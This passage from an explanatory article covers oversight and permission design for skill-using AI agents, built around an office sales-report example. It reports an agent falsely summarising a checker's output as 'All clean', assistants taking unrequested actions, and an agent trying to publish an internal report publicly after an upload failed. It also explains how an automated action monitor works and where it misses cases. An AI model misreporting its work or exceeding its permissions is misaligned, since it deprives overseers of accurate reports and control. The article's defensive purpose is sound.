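The evidence must also support the statement. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reduced a code checker's output to a line saying that the checker had checked 236 files and applied no fixes, then reported "All clean". The line showed that the check had finished, but not whether it had found errors. In the office, "upload succeeded" would be similarly weak evidence that the link is private.

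A second model could select the decisions that a person should check. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, tested eight models on this task with real coding sessions in which users had later objected to something. Organising the evidence into a graph usually helped, but the best score for identifying the decision to check was only about 0.52 out of 1. Such a model can direct a reviewer's attention, but if it flags nothing, that is weak evidence that nothing needs checking.

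### Asking only about serious effects

An agent could run without approval until it is about to do something irreversible or affect someone outside the office. For the sales report, it would pack the archive without asking but would need approval for the outside copy, the link and the email.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a version of this with 113 people who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group reviewed every action. A second group reviewed only the actions that a model selected. The third group set rules in advance by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, which were spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

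| Method | Average requests | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Approve actions selected by a model | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules by consequence | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The rules reduced the number of requests but gave the weakest protection, mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the assistant asked about an unrequested action, participants approved it 66.8 per cent of the time. They may have felt that their rules already protected them, but the study did not test that explanation. Some later participants were assigned only to the rules group, so the comparison was not fully random.

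The categories may still be useful if the office makes some decisions in advance. For example, it could adopt the rule "never create an open link to a sales folder" instead of "ask before sharing", which leaves the decision to someone who may be tired or in a hurry.

An automated check can take over some of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls before an action runs. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it that an action is safe. The model missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it.

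In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the check stopped it. Anthropic has since given the check information about whether the destination of a code upload is public or private. The office's check needs the same information about the office's storage service, because a check that receives only `weekly_report("sales")` has no grounds to block the call.

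### Previews and undo

A preview lets the agent prepare an action without completing it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends drafts, trial runs and other reversible choices where possible. *Cordon* (2026) applies the idea to a whole task by holding its outward effects until they have been checked together. This suits the open link, because the danger there comes from several steps combined.

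In the office, the email must include a link that `upload` has not yet created. The harness could show a placeholder in the preview, or upload the archive privately and open access only after approval. Uploading first is safe only if the service keeps the link private until approval.

Undo is useful for mistakes that a preview misses, but few systems provide it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, finds some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could reverse effects on outside systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recovery systems and finds that all of them depend on the outside service once an effect has left the agent's control. An "undo" button should therefore show what it will reverse and what will remain.

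These sources support previews and undo as engineering methods, but they do not show how often previews lead people to notice harmful effects.

### Permissions that narrow at each call

A skill does not need every permission that its caller has. If P(s) is the set of permissions a skill has during a run and N(c) is what a skill c needs, the harness can give c only

P(c) = P(s) ∩ N(c)

when s calls it. A permission that disappears at one level can't return further down.

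Suppose the user allows `weekly_report` to read the sales folder, create a temporary archive, share that archive with the sales team and email the team. The permissions then narrow as follows:

| Skill | Permissions it receives |
|---|---|
| `share` | Read the sales folder, create the archive, share it with the sales team |
| `collect` | Read the sales folder, create the archive |
| `list_files` | Read the names of the files in the sales folder |
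| `upload` | Read the archive, share it with the sales team |

`upload` has no permission to create a link that anyone can open, so the harness should refuse the upload unless the service can make the link private. This works even if no person notices the problem, but only if the permissions distinguish "share with the team" from "share with anyone". It also wouldn't stop the nightly backup, which runs later under its own permissions.

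Bhardwaj's delegation rule and the object capabilities in TACIT rest on a similar principle. Their experiments, described earlier, did not test whether narrowing permissions at every call prevents accidental effects in a skill library. Still, Anthropic gives a practical reason to check delegation. Inside a subagent, the main agent's instruction looks like a request from the user, so even an unauthorised task can seem approved. Anthropic's automated check therefore examines the task when the main agent hands it over, and the subagent's actions again before the result comes back.

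### Sampling routine runs

Once the first few runs have passed a full check, the office could review a random sample of the rest. Hossain, Yan and Anthropic did not test this in the studies above, so the case for it here is based on arithmetic.

If the office reviews 10 per cent of its weekly reports and every report creates an open link, it has a 99.6 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵²) of reviewing at least one faulty run within a year. But the first review comes after ten weeks on average, and the links are open all that time. A fault that occurs only once has a 90 per cent chance of falling outside the sample.

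The reviewer also has to notice the fault. If the reviewer caught it only 13.6 per cent of the time, as in Anthropic's study, and each review were independent, the chance of finding it within a year would fall to about 51 per cent. Sampling therefore suits harmless, repeated effects better than public links. The office should fully review the first run after any change to a skill, the model or an outside service.

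### Logging and oversight under EU law

The EU AI Act sets rules for *high-risk* systems, including many used in hiring or credit decisions. An agent that only emails sales reports would usually not be high-risk. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.

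Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively, but it does not require a person to approve every action. Depending on the circumstances, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for problems, resist relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it.

Both duties apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 and August 2027, respectively.

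Neither article mentions nested calls. They do not specify whether a log must contain every call or only the top-level one, whether an approval covers effects the approver could not see, or who must record a setting chosen by an outside service. An office could argue that an entry for `weekly_report("sales")` records the event, but that entry alone would not help anyone trace the open link.

### A checklist for judging an audit

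A reader can ask these questions of any audit of a skill-using agent:

1. Does it identify the exact versions of the skills, model and harness, and include the agent's built-in tools?
2. Does it list the effects of each top-level skill, including those of nested calls and outside services' default settings?
3. Did the auditor examine skills together, including connections through shared files and text in the model's context?
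4. Did the tests start from a clean state, compare everything that changed, and separate "no harm found" from "the test never reached this step"?
5. Can the auditor pick a real effect, such as an open link, and trace it back to the data, the call and the permission behind it?
6. Does the approval screen show that effect, and does the summary rely on evidence other than the agent's own account?
7. Has anyone measured whether reviewers notice a planted harmful request at the end of a normal working day?
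8. Which effects can the office prevent or reverse, and has it tried to do so?
9. Which changes to skills, models, settings or outside services require a new audit, and who watches for them?
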